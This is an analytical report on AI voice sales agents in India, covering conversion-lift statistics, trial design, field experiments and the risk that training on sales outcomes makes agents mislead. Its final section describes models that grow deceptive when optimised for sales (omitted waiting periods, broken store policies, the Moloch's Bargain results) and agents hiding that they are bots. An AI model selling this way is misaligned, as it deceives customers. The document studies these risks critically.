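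Promotional text gives larger numbers. The announcement's headline material advertises "up to 50% higher conversions", and Outlook Business gives a range of 45–50%, citing the company, although no described deployment reached 50%. Inc42's report, in the copy on philippineselectionph, gives "up to 45%" for the same agents at the same time. The directory Voice AI Space lists "up to an 80%+ increase", which contradicts itself by making 80% both a maximum and a minimum. It names no customer and describes no comparison, so I would give the 80% no weight.

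### What a 45% lift means

A 45% relative lift raises a 2.0% conversion rate to 2.9%. The absolute lift is 0.9 percentage points, so 29 of every 1,000 leads buy instead of 20.

The number of extra sales from a 45% lift depends on the starting conversion rate. For every 10,000 leads, the lift brings nine extra sales if the humans converted 0.2%, 90 if they converted 2%, and 450 if they converted 10%. Arrowhead has released the 45% figure without a starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many extra policies it represents.

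The word "conversion" also needs a definition. Arrowhead's agents can send a link during the call, and the customer then has to open it and finish the purchase. RevRag AI warns buyers to count completed links instead of calls, because many people say yes on the phone and never finish. This is good advice, though it also serves the interests of RevRag AI, which sells an agent that works inside the lender's app and needs no link. Suppose 60 of 1,000 customers agree to receive a link from a human, and 30 of them pay. Of another 1,000 customers, 87 agree to receive one from a voice agent, and 30 of them pay. The voice agent gets 45% more agreements but makes the same number of sales.

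The base of the rate affects the lift as well. Suppose that a human team and a voice agent both work from a list of 1,000 leads, and the humans run out of time after 600. With these invented counts, each possible base gives a different lift:

| | Human callers | AI agent | Relative lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 600 | 1,000 | |
| Conversations | 240 | 320 | |
| Sales | 12 | 24 | |
| Sales per lead on the list | 1.2% | 2.4% | 100% |
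| Sales per call | 2.0% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Sales per conversation | 5.0% | 7.5% | 50% |

All three lifts are correct. The 100% is the largest because it includes the 400 leads that the humans never called. Only the 50% is much use for judging what happened after someone answered the phone. Vendors' own tests can also give the AI more calling capacity than the humans. In VoiceGenie's *AI Voice Agent vs Human SDR* (an SDR is a sales development representative, who makes first contact with potential customers), the AI agent called eight leads at once, while three human callers could call only three. VoiceGenie itself considers humans better at negotiating and closing.

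It is unclear from RevRag AI's summary how the agent and the human callers at Tata 1mg shared "the same leads." If both worked through one list, the second caller may have found that the keenest buyers had already said yes, or may have benefited from the first caller's explanation. A 15% advantage would be remarkable if the agent called only after the humans had failed. If it called first, the advantage might come from getting the easy sales. The order wouldn't matter if Arrowhead split the list at random between the agent and the humans.

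### Reaching more people or persuading them better

The number of sales from a list is the number of leads, times the share who are called, times the share of those called who buy. An AI agent can raise sales by increasing either share. The share called depends mostly on capacity, where software has an obvious advantage because it can make thousands of calls at once. Persuading a larger share of those people to buy is harder, and that seems to be what "higher conversion than human agents" means.

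In an invented example, a lender has 100,000 leads. Its human team has time to call 20,000 and sells to 2% of those, making 400 sales. A voice agent calls all 100,000 and sells to 1% of them, making 1,000 sales. The agent's conversion rate per person called is half the human team's, but its rate per lead on the list is 1% compared with 0.4%, a lift of 150%.

The agent isn't necessarily less persuasive, though, because sales teams usually call their most promising leads first. If the agent also sold to 2% of the best 20,000 leads and then to 0.75% of the remaining 80,000, it would match the humans on the leads they called but still average 1%, with the same 1,000 sales. So a simple comparison of rates can be unfair to the agent as well as to the humans.

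Calling more of the leads could also fully explain a 45% lift. If a human team called 60% of its list and the agent called 87%, sales per lead would rise by 45% even if the agent were no more persuasive than the team. This wouldn't explain the health insurance result if Arrowhead counted only people who answered, but it hasn't published which people it counted.

The renewals result is the easiest to explain this way, because Arrowhead says that human agents lacked capacity. In another invented example, an insurer's staff call 40% of the customers whose policies are due. Of those called, 60% renew, compared with 45% of the rest, so the overall renewal rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%. If a voice agent that is as persuasive as the staff then calls everyone, 60% renew. That is a relative rise of about 18%, close to the reported 20%.

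Even this example assumes that the calls caused the whole gap between 60% and 45%. Staff may have called loyal customers first, many of whom would have renewed anyway. If the calls caused only half the gap, extending them to everyone would lift the remaining customers from 45% to 52.5% and the overall rate to 55.5%, a rise of about 9%. For the rise to reach 20%, the agent would have to be more persuasive than the staff, or something else, such as the tax cut, would have to help.

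Arrowhead's agents might also be more persuasive than human sellers. The company says they copy the behaviour of a client's top sellers. If a team's average conversion rate is 2% and its best people manage 3%, software that matched the best people would beat the average by 50%. Language could help too, since the agents can switch to Tamil or Kannada for a customer whom a Hindi-speaking seller would lose. A client could test this by checking whether the lift is largest among customers whose language few of the human sellers spoke.

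### A fair test

A lender could separate these explanations with an ordinary randomised trial. Software would assign each lead to a human or to the agent before anyone dialled, so that the two groups differed only by chance. The rest is mostly a matter of keeping other things equal:

- Both groups sell the same products at the same prices, during the same hours and with the same number of attempts per lead. Otherwise an agent that calls back six times will beat a human who calls once, whatever either of them says.
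- The rate is completed sales divided by all the leads assigned to the group, including those who never answered. The lender chooses this base before the trial and doesn't change it afterwards.
- Sales count only after customers have had time to change their minds. Indian buyers of life and health insurance have a 30-day "free look" period in which they can return a policy. The lender should also compare complaints and, a year later, renewals.
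- The agent introduces itself as it will in normal use. Arrowhead's announcement boasts that customers don't realise they are speaking to a bot, so its results may not carry over to calls that begin with a disclosure.

Counting cancellations can change the result a lot. Suppose the agent sells 290 policies to 10,000 leads and humans sell 200 to another 10,000, a lift of 45%. If 20% of the agent's buyers cancel and only 5% of the humans' do, the agent has 232 policies left and the humans have 190, so the lift falls to 22%. A human or AI seller that glosses over a waiting period will have a better conversion rate on the day of the call.

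These rules hold reach constant, so the trial measures persuasion. A lender that wants to know the total effect on its business can run a second trial in which each side calls as many of its assigned leads as it normally would. For renewals, it should also leave a small random group uncalled, because about half the customers may renew without a call.

The trial has to be fairly large because sales are rare. With 1,000 leads in each group and true rates of 2.0% and 2.9%, the lender would expect 20 sales against 29. But two equally good sellers who both convert 2% would differ by nine or more sales about one time in six, just by luck. The usual formula for the number of leads in each group is

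n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two conversion rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. At 5% significance, a trial of equally good sellers has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. At 80% power, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For 2.0% and 2.9%, n is about 4,600 leads per group.

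Detecting a lift as small as Tata 1mg's 15% requires far more leads. If the starting rate is 2.0%, detecting a rise to 2.3% requires about 36,700 leads per group. If the starting rate is 10%, a 15% lift requires about 6,700 per group. So the Tata 1mg figure could be solid or mostly noise, depending on the starting rate and the number of leads.

A large lender could easily manage 4,600 leads per group. If a human caller gets through 100 leads a day, ten callers would finish their half in a week. Vendors also know how to run such experiments. SquadStack's *How a Leading Indian Fintech Lifted Merchant Loan Conversions by 74%* describes tests on live calls in which the company varied either the script or the voice and kept the other constant. It judged the results by whether merchants chose a loan offer and signed the agreement. The same method applies when a human team replaces one of the scripts,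 though the test is harder to run because people fall ill and talk to each other about their calls.

Arrowhead's clients probably already have most of the necessary data. According to RevRag AI, the software counts how many people each campaign dialled, connected with, engaged and converted, and it keeps recordings and transcripts. Comparing those four counts for the health insurance deployment with the human team's would show whether the 45% came from how many people were reached or from the conversations themselves. Clients may be reluctant to publish the counts, because a lender's conversion rate is useful to its competitors.

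### The case for the company

Arrowhead could fairly reply that its customers don't much care whether better arguments or more phone calls produce a sale. In the invented lending example, the agent brought in 600 sales that the human team would never have made, and the lender earns the same interest on each loan either way. The announcement is fairly open about the role of call volume. It attributes the renewals result to calling everyone, and Agarwal mentions Paytm's larger volume alongside its conversion rate.

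The relevant figure is then the cost per sale. RevRag AI points out that Arrowhead charges for each connected minute whether or not the customer buys. If calls last equally long and equal shares of people answer, an AI agent with half the conversion rate of a human uses twice as many minutes per sale, so it is cheaper only if each minute costs less than half as much. Arrowhead doesn't publish its rates, but software could plausibly cost that little, particularly for simple calls. A 20-minute conversation about a health policy would cost more than a simple call, even if the customer had no intention of buying.

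The company's other good argument is that customers have seen their own results. A lender can compare this month's loans with last year's, and it has no reason to keep paying for an agent that loses it money. L&T Finance still called Arrowhead its partner a year after choosing it in a contest. This is good evidence that the agents are worth their price to some clients, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage lift, because a client would presumably renew at a 10% lift, or even with no lift if the agents lowered its costs.

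RevRag AI reports that Arrowhead also lets clients pay for outcomes, such as qualified leads, booked appointments or successful collections, once Arrowhead has reviewed the economics of the work. Arrowhead would then share some of the risk, because it would lose money on these contracts if its agents performed badly. The examples don't include completed insurance or loan sales, and Arrowhead hasn't disclosed how many clients pay this way.

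Cost savings seem to be more common than extra sales among Indian companies that use voice AI. IANS reports that in the Nasscom and Krisp survey, 61% of organisations said the cost per eligible interaction had fallen by more than 20%. Only about 30% of those using the technology at scale reported a positive effect on revenue. Many of them use it for customer support, which can save money but is unlikely to raise revenue, so the survey doesn't show that sales agents usually fail. But if conversion gains of 45% were typical, more of the companies using voice AI at scale would probably have reported higher revenue.

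## Field experiments comparing AI callers with human callers

Researchers have run randomised experiments that gave AI and human callers the same job with real customers or applicants, and the results differ widely. An early sales bot did as well as good human sellers until customers learned it was a bot. AI debt collectors did much worse than humans, while an AI job interviewer did slightly better. In 2026 a text-chat AI shopping assistant matched human staff. None of these experiments tested sales calls in India, so their relevance to Arrowhead depends on how closely each resembles a long call about a health policy or a loan.

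### A sales bot from 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a bot or a human. The bot held a highly structured conversation, years before voice agents ran on large language models. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the offer as an attractive loan renewal, to which the customer gave a single answer within about a minute.

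Bots that didn't disclose they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When bots disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. If proficient workers made ten sales in 100 calls, a bot that did so would have made about two, roughly as many as an inexperienced worker.

The bot was equally competent with and without the disclosure, so the fall seems to reflect what customers think of machines. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had shorter calls, and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller when the disclosure came late instead of at the start, and when the customer had earlier experience with AI.

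Luo warned in Fox School's *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* that sales could fall just as far if the customer "realizes it's just a robot on the line". The warning goes beyond the abstract's findings, since the experiment varied what the bot disclosed, not what customers guessed. But it matters for Arrowhead, which boasts in its announcement that customers don't notice. A customer has far more chances to notice during a 20-minute call than during a one-minute call.

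This is the only one of the four experiments that tested selling a financial product by phone. It's weak evidence that AI can sell health insurance as well as a good human, because customers renewing a loan already know the lender and only have to say yes. The 80% figure is also a poor guide to how customers would react now, because far more of them have used AI.

### Newer evidence on disclosure

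Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. In their experiment, an automated dispatcher at YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing that the dispatcher was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. Making it sound more human, for example with interjections, increased the response rate.

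The journal's reference number for the paper dates from 2022, so this dispatcher was probably an older type of bot too. If so, better language models can't explain why disclosure did so much less harm than in 2019. The difference might come from the task. A driver presumably responds to a dispatcher to get work and doesn't need to like or trust the caller much, while a borrower has to believe the caller's description of a loan.

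*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change the views of 1,500 British adults on policy issues. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 13.1 points when it disclosed that it was an AI, about as much as when it disclosed nothing. When it also disclosed that it was trying to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

Neither result transfers easily to a phone call. Most people who open a chat window assume they are typing to software, so a label adds no information. Someone who answers the phone to a natural voice is more likely to assume the caller is human, and may be surprised to learn otherwise. Customers already know that the intent of a sales call is to sell them something.

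Disclosure had little effect in two other settings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that "Sponsored" labels on products did little to help online shoppers notice that a chatbot was steering them. Schanke, Burtch and Ray ran laboratory experiments with voice agents and found no evidence that disclosure affected trust in an investment game.

Disclosing that the caller is an AI therefore probably reduces purchases by well under 80% today. The size of the reduction is hard to tell because none of these newer experiments measured purchases made on a phone call.

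### A shopping assistant that introduces itself as AI

The most recent trial did measure purchases, but in text chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested an AI sales agent called Javo on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that operates Javo. The company further trained an openly available language model on 4.6 million commercial conversations.

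Twenty of the sites, which sold furniture, beauty products, hotel rooms and holiday rentals, already had staff answering customers by live chat. Software randomly assigned each visitor to a version of the site, and the comparison included only visitors who first arrived while staff were on duty. Some could chat with one of the sites' 59 human sellers, and others with Javo, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant.

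Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo bought or booked, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to human staff. The margin of error runs from Javo doing 5% worse than the humans to 6% better. Satisfaction scores were almost the same, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, and one with a human cost $3.40.

Tannenbaum's stake in the result is one reason for caution about this tie. Nobody registered the study in advance, and the paper mentions no independent check of the statistics. The paper also gives two different limits for how far Javo could fall short of the humans and still count as no worse, 10% in the plan and 7% in the results, although Javo passed under both.

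Visitors also chose whether to chat, and the human and AI chat windows looked different, so they may have attracted different people. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the comparison includes only visitors who chose to chat. About 8.1% of visitors who could chat with Javo sent a message across all 100 sites, compared with 5.8% of those who could chat with a human across only 20 sites. Javo may have been the better seller if it drew in more people who were just browsing, or the worse one if it drew in keener buyers.

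The trial also compared Javo with no chat agent, and revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a similar comparison from 2023, in which 44,614 online shoppers got either an AI agent or an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. Tannenbaum cites a 16.3% rise in sales from an AI agent compared with no service. These gains only require the AI to do better than no agent, as do the extra sales that Arrowhead's clients get from calling more of their leads.

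One result supports Arrowhead's decision to train its own models. Javo converted 21.6% more of the visitors who used the chat than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did with the same interface, product data and safeguards. But GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might close the gap.

However, this trial was very different from an insurance call. Visitors had come to a site on their own, many of them presumably to buy something, whereas Arrowhead's agents interrupt people. On the three financial advice sites in the trial, Javo could explain services and book consultations but not recommend any product.

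### AI callers and overdue loans

Arrowhead's agents also chase overdue loan payments, and the experimental evidence on AI callers in that job is unfavourable. Choi and colleagues studied debts that became overdue in 2021 and 2022 at a large Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers.

The AI was from an older generation and had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as artificial. Its software sorted whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt, and then chose a scripted reply. If a borrower yelled or complained about the calls, which fitted no category, the software gave its closing words and ended the call.

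Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the debts whose borrowers had fallen behind for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). Calls began on day 2 after the due date. Human callers handled a randomly chosen half of these debts from the start. AI callers handled the other half for four days, and humans took over on day 6.

The researchers measured how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid. They gave slightly less weight to later payments because the lender could have lent that money to someone else in the meantime.

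| Day after due date | Shortfall of the AI-first group, in percentage points of the overdue amount | Shortfall relative to the human-only group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 33% |
| 5 | 12 | 24% |
| 10 | 2 | |
| 30 | 0.8 | |
| 360 | 0.7 | about 1% |

By day 5, human callers had collected about half of the overdue money and AI callers about 38%. Humans then took over from the AI callers and closed most of the gap within days, but a difference of 0.7 percentage points remained permanently.

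Borrowers whom the AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments. They were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss the next payment, which 60% of the other group missed, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

Surprisingly, four days of AI calls still affected repayment a year later. Borrowers whose first call came from a human on a weekend, or from a new employee, also repaid less at first but mostly caught up within days. This difference suggests that borrowers resented hearing from a machine. But even the new employees were far better collectors than the AI, so Choi and colleagues can't rule out that an equally ineffective human would have done as much harm.

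The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with the AI permanently instead of passing them to human callers, so the researchers compared debts just below that line with debts just above it. The AI's shortfall peaked at 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year.

### Why borrowers paid the machine less

To find out why the AI did worse, the researchers looked at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a human as on the AI in the first ten seconds, but conversations with the AI lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for humans. Borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

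The promises that the AI did get were weaker predictors of payment. Among borrowers who spoke to a human, those who made a promise were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who didn't. With the AI, the difference was 13 points.

Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. People may not think they owe a machine anything, and may find it less embarrassing to break their word to one. These figures don't prove it, because borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who did may have differed in other ways. But there is a good argument for it. A caller who gets few promises should get them mainly from people who meant to pay anyway, so promises made to the AI should have been more reliable than those made to humans.

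Other explanations account for only part of the gap. Human callers rang each borrower 29% more often on the first day, but the researchers attribute less than 2 points of that day's 9-point gap to the longer waits between AI calls. Humans also rang more of the borrowers' relatives and colleagues, which puts social pressure on a borrower to pay. From April 2022 the lender stopped all callers from calling relatives and colleagues before day 5, and the AI still collected about 9 points less by day 4.

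The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study, mostly to improve how well it recognised and understood speech, and the upgrades helped a little. The largest gain came between the first and fourth versions, when the amount collected by day 5 rose by 3 points, but the gap between the AI and the human callers remained wide.

A lender might accept a lower collection rate from a cheaper caller. Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' salaries and found that the AI eventually became about as profitable as humans on small debts but remained less profitable on large ones. The calculation omits the cost of recruiting and managing staff, which would favour the AI, and the cost of developing the software, which would favour the humans. Indian wages would also change the result. But the same basic logic applies to insurance, where a cheaper caller who sells less loses the insurer more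 money when each sale is worth more.

### AI job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a voice agent much more like Arrowhead's. The agent, a cascade built around a large language model, interviewed applicants by phone for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. These structured interviews take a human recruiter 10 to 20 minutes.

The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received about 70,000 applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned 40,103 of them to an interview with an AI and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let another 13,396 choose. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a written test, and decided whom to hire.

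| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The firm's own recruiters had expected otherwise, with 61% predicting lower-quality interviews from the AI.

The improvement probably came from consistency. The AI covered nine topics in a typical interview, compared with five for the humans, so the recruiters had more information when deciding. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel argue that consistency is AI's main advantage when many people do the same interviewing job in slightly different ways.

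Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants higher scores. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. The newer version of the paper also found no decline in the hires' productivity. If recruiters had merely been more lenient, the extra hires should have been worse.

The study is more independent than Tannenbaum's. The researchers registered it in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis. However, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

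A voice agent that discloses that it is an AI can conduct a structured phone conversation at least as well as the average professional. This is encouraging for Arrowhead in one respect, because part of an insurance call is also an interview, in which the seller has to ask about age, family, illnesses and existing cover. An agent that never skips a question could do this better than a tired human, and it might never forget to mention a waiting period.

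The interviews are weaker evidence about the persuasive part of a sales call, because applicants want the job and have to finish the interview to get it, while someone who gets an unexpected call about insurance loses nothing by hanging up. Even so, about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, a share that would probably be higher among people who hadn't asked for a call. Another 7% ran into technical trouble.

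In the third group, 78% of applicants chose the AI. That may partly reflect how the firm offered the choice, because applicants who didn't answer in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Jabarian is cautious about generalizing the findings, saying in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

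### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the person had to do | Type of AI | Did people know? | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Accept a loan renewal | Structured voice bot | Only if the bot disclosed it | Equal to proficient sellers, about 80% fewer sales after disclosure |
| Choi and colleagues | Repay an overdue debt | Scripted voice bot, 2021–22 | Yes, from the voice | 24% less money by day 5 |
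| Jabarian and Henkel | Answer interview questions | Voice agent with a large language model, 2025 | Yes | 12% more job offers |
| Tannenbaum | Buy goods or book a trip | Text agent with a large language model, 2026 | Yes | No clear difference |

The two older systems did badly when people knew they were talking to a machine, and the two newer ones didn't. Large language models probably explain part of the change. The debt-collection system couldn't respond to anything outside its seven categories, while a current agent can follow an unusual excuse and answer it.

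But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this from the table. A 2019 experiment cleanly isolated the effect of disclosure, and the debt collector's upgrades provided a direct test of software quality. The studies tested no other factor directly, and none of them used the same AI while varying whether the person had to part with money.

How well AI callers do may depend on how much people already want what the caller is offering. Money alone can't explain the AI's failures if Tannenbaum's result is right, because shoppers bought as much from Javo as from humans. Job applicants wanted work, and visitors to a furniture site were often looking for furniture. Borrowers in arrears gained little from paying today instead of next week, so the caller had to push them, and the AI fell furthest behind humans at this task. This explanation fits all four experiments except for the collapse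 after disclosure in 2019, when customers turned down an attractive offer. It is also hard to test with these data, because one of the weakest systems did the job that needed the most pushing.

Health insurance probably falls in between. A customer who has asked for a quote is a bit like the shopper, but one whose name came from a bank's list needs more persuading to pay now for protection against an illness that may never come. If this explanation is right, an agent's results should depend heavily on where the client gets its leads, which is another reason to distrust a single conversion figure for all clients.

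### From a one-minute offer to a 20-minute sale

The later parts of a sales call seem harder for AI than the opening. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an agent modelled on recordings of human sales calls, much as Arrowhead claims its agents copy a client's best sellers. Seven experienced evaluators scored recordings without knowing which came from the AI. The agent matched the human sellers at introducing itself and explaining the product, but was worse at answering objections and pressing for a sale, especially with difficult customers.

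The developers then rewrote its instructions and trained it further, which closed much of the gap. The ratings were based on recordings, so they don't show whether anyone would have bought. They do suggest why success with a one-minute renewal offer poorly predicts success with a health policy. A short call is mostly introduction and explanation, while a long one gives the customer time to bring up a cheaper rival, a bad experience with a claim, or a spouse who has to agree.

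Renewals are easier for AI callers than sales of new policies. In the comparison of small debts, the AI's long-run shortfall shrank to about 2% among borrowers with good credit scores. Choi and colleagues think these borrowers mainly needed a reminder, which a machine can give as well as a person. A policyholder who has forgotten the due date is in a similar position. Arrowhead's renewals result is therefore more believable than a large gain in persuading people to buy new policies.

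A customer who gets a payment link for a new policy and says "I'll do it this evening" has made a promise much like the borrower's. If customers feel less bound by what they tell a machine, more of them will leave the link unopened. An insurer could reduce these losses by having the AI agent stay on the line until the payment goes through, or by having a human follow up. The debt experiment suggests that human follow-up recovers most of what the AI loses.

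The lasting damage in that experiment is also a warning for insurers, who often earn most of their profit from customers who renew for years. A conversion rate measured on the day of the call wouldn't capture a fall of one or two percentage points in renewals. But a modern AI voice may not annoy people the way a synthetic one did in 2021, and buying a policy is more pleasant than facing a demand for payment.

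Disclosing that the caller is an AI could change Arrowhead's results more than any of this. Suppose human sellers convert 2.0% of leads and an undisclosed agent converts 2.9%, which is the 45% lift Arrowhead advertises. If disclosure reduced sales by 11%, as it reduced the truck drivers' responses, the agent would convert about 2.6%, a 29% lift. A 31% reduction would eliminate the lift. An 80% reduction, as in the 2019 study, would leave the agent converting 0.6%, less than a third of the human rate.

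Arrowhead or any of its clients could find out which of these is closest by randomly varying the agent's first sentence. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting an 80% fall from a 2.9% conversion rate takes about 500 leads per group, which software can call in an afternoon. Detecting an 11% fall takes about 41,000 per group, which is still manageable for a large lender whose agents make thousands of calls at once.

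## Whether training a model to sell makes it mislead

Devyani Gupta argues for replacing large human sales teams partly because they mis-sell and produce inconsistent results. This is a good argument, since a voice agent can explain a policy the same way on its first call of the day and its five-hundredth, and it earns no personal commission. Software can check the full recordings and transcripts of its calls. A lender that finds a misleading sentence in the script can correct it once for all future calls instead of retraining 200 people.

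Recordings are the weakest part of this argument, because a lender can record and check human callers too. Arrowhead's first product did this. Consistency is also a drawback when an agent's script contains a wrong sentence, because the agent repeats it to everyone.

The larger worry is that training can work like a sales commission. If a developer keeps whichever changes to the agent raise its conversion rate, training rewards each sale whether or not the product suits the customer.

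### Complaints about the present system

Complaints about mis-selling are rising in India. Customers made 26,667 complaints about unfair business practices by life insurers in the year to March 2025, up 14% from 23,335 a year earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *Regulator Irdai Flags Rising Mis-Selling Complaints, Urges Root Cause Analysis By Insurers* (2026). Total complaints against life insurers stayed at about 120,000, so the share about unfair practices rose from 19% to 22%.

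Health insurance mis-selling can be counted under other types of complaint. Angel One's *IRDAI Data Reveals 41% Spike in Health Insurance Grievances* attributes the increase mainly to disputes over claims, including cases where an exclusion came up only when the customer claimed. In some of those cases, the seller may never have mentioned the exclusion.

These figures support Gupta's premise that the present system misleads many people. But they also cover policies sold by bank branches, agents and brokers, so they don't show that phone teams are mainly responsible.

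Commission is a plausible cause of misleading sales. Business Today's *Insurance commissions grew up to 6 times faster than premiums* (2026) describes this growth in some sales channels. Business Today's *Insurance commission overhaul* (2026) reports that the regulator, IRDAI, has considered spreading commission over the life of a policy instead of paying most of it upfront. A seller who is paid upfront has little reason to care whether the customer keeps the policy. If a developer measures an AI agent only by same-day sales, the agent's results likewise don't depend on whether the customer keeps the policy.

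### How a sale changes the agent

The process starts with labeling the transcript, which the software can mark as a sale once the customer pays or as a failure once the payment link expires.

The developer can use these labels to choose between scripts. Suppose 1,000 customers with an existing illness hear a full explanation of the waiting period and 20 of them buy. Another 1,000 hear a shorter answer that leaves it out, and 29 buy. The shorter answer leads to 45% more sales, so the developer puts it in the script, even if nobody meant to mislead customers.

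Software can also rewrite the prompt, the written instructions given to the language model. Coval's *Voice AI Continuous Improvement* describes a cycle in which software records conversations, scores them, looks for patterns and updates the agent's prompts and call handling. Gulati's *Self-Improving Voice Agents* (2026) presents a tool that diagnoses failed tests and edits the prompt. Coval and Gulati's company both sell such tools. The cycle improves whatever the tests score, so it could make an agent more honest if the tests measured honesty.

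The deepest change is to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Tannenbaum explains that Javo, the text-chat sales agent that matched human staff, first learned to imitate sellers in real conversations. It then trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress towards a sale, such as a booking, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught it rules, such as making only claims found in the shop's catalogue.

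Tannenbaum also tested a version without the rule examples:

| Version of Javo | Sales benchmark (0–10) | Store-policy test |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained to sell, without rule examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

Training the model to sell made it worse at following store policy, but the rule examples raised its compliance above the original level. With them, the sales score fell only from 7.13 to 7.01, which is within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at that score would still have picked the version that broke more rules. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which includes financial services and scores both the quality of the selling and the simulated customer's intention to buy.

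Arrowhead hasn't disclosed whether it uses sales outcomes to change its prompts or model weights. It has its own small language model, so it could retrain the weights. In StartupTalky's copy of the funding announcement, the company promises the "highest-converting conversations".

Copying a client's best sellers, as Arrowhead says its agents do, can teach the agents to mis-sell even without further training. In a team of 50, for example, 45 sellers might explain the waiting period and convert 2% of leads, while five skip it and convert 3%. Choosing the top five by conversion rate would then select the sellers who mislead people. Arrowhead's first product leaves it better placed than most companies to remove misleading calls from its examples, but it hasn't said whether it does.

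### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less honest. They ran similar experiments on election campaigning and social media.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 8 billion weights each. The models wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, using 1,024 product descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed them to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description.

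OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the buyers by playing 20 characters, many apparently from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose one product to buy.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the pitch that most buyers preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. If a is the product description and m the winning pitch with its reasoning, training minimises

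L = −log π(m | a)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to that text. The text feedback method adds a second task, predicting what each of the 20 buyers thought of the two pitches:

L = −log π(m | a) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, both pitches)

where tᵢ is the comment from buyer i. Neither formula has a term for accuracy, so a false claim that wins buyers counts as a success.

After training, GPT-4o judged whether each pitch was likely to involve an unfair or deceptive practice under US consumer law. These are the results:

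| Model and method | Buyers who chose the trained model's pitch | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training | Relative rise in flagged pitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

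The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different models. The Llama model with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in pitches flagged as deceptive, and the model with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9%. The abstract also uses "sales" loosely. Every buyer had to choose between the trained Llama model and its untrained version, and 56.3% chose the trained one, which is 6.3 percentage points above an even split.

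The 14% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. It is also fragile, because it comes entirely from one of the three times GPT-4o judged the pitches. In the other two runs, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

Qwen became more deceptive without selling more, so a company that relies on sales figures to detect deception could miss it.

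The strongest evidence is in the appendix, where El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1% of choices, and the share of its pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. That share was higher in all three runs after training than in any of the three before it. The average share of flagged pitches rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, although several of the increases were small enough to be noise.

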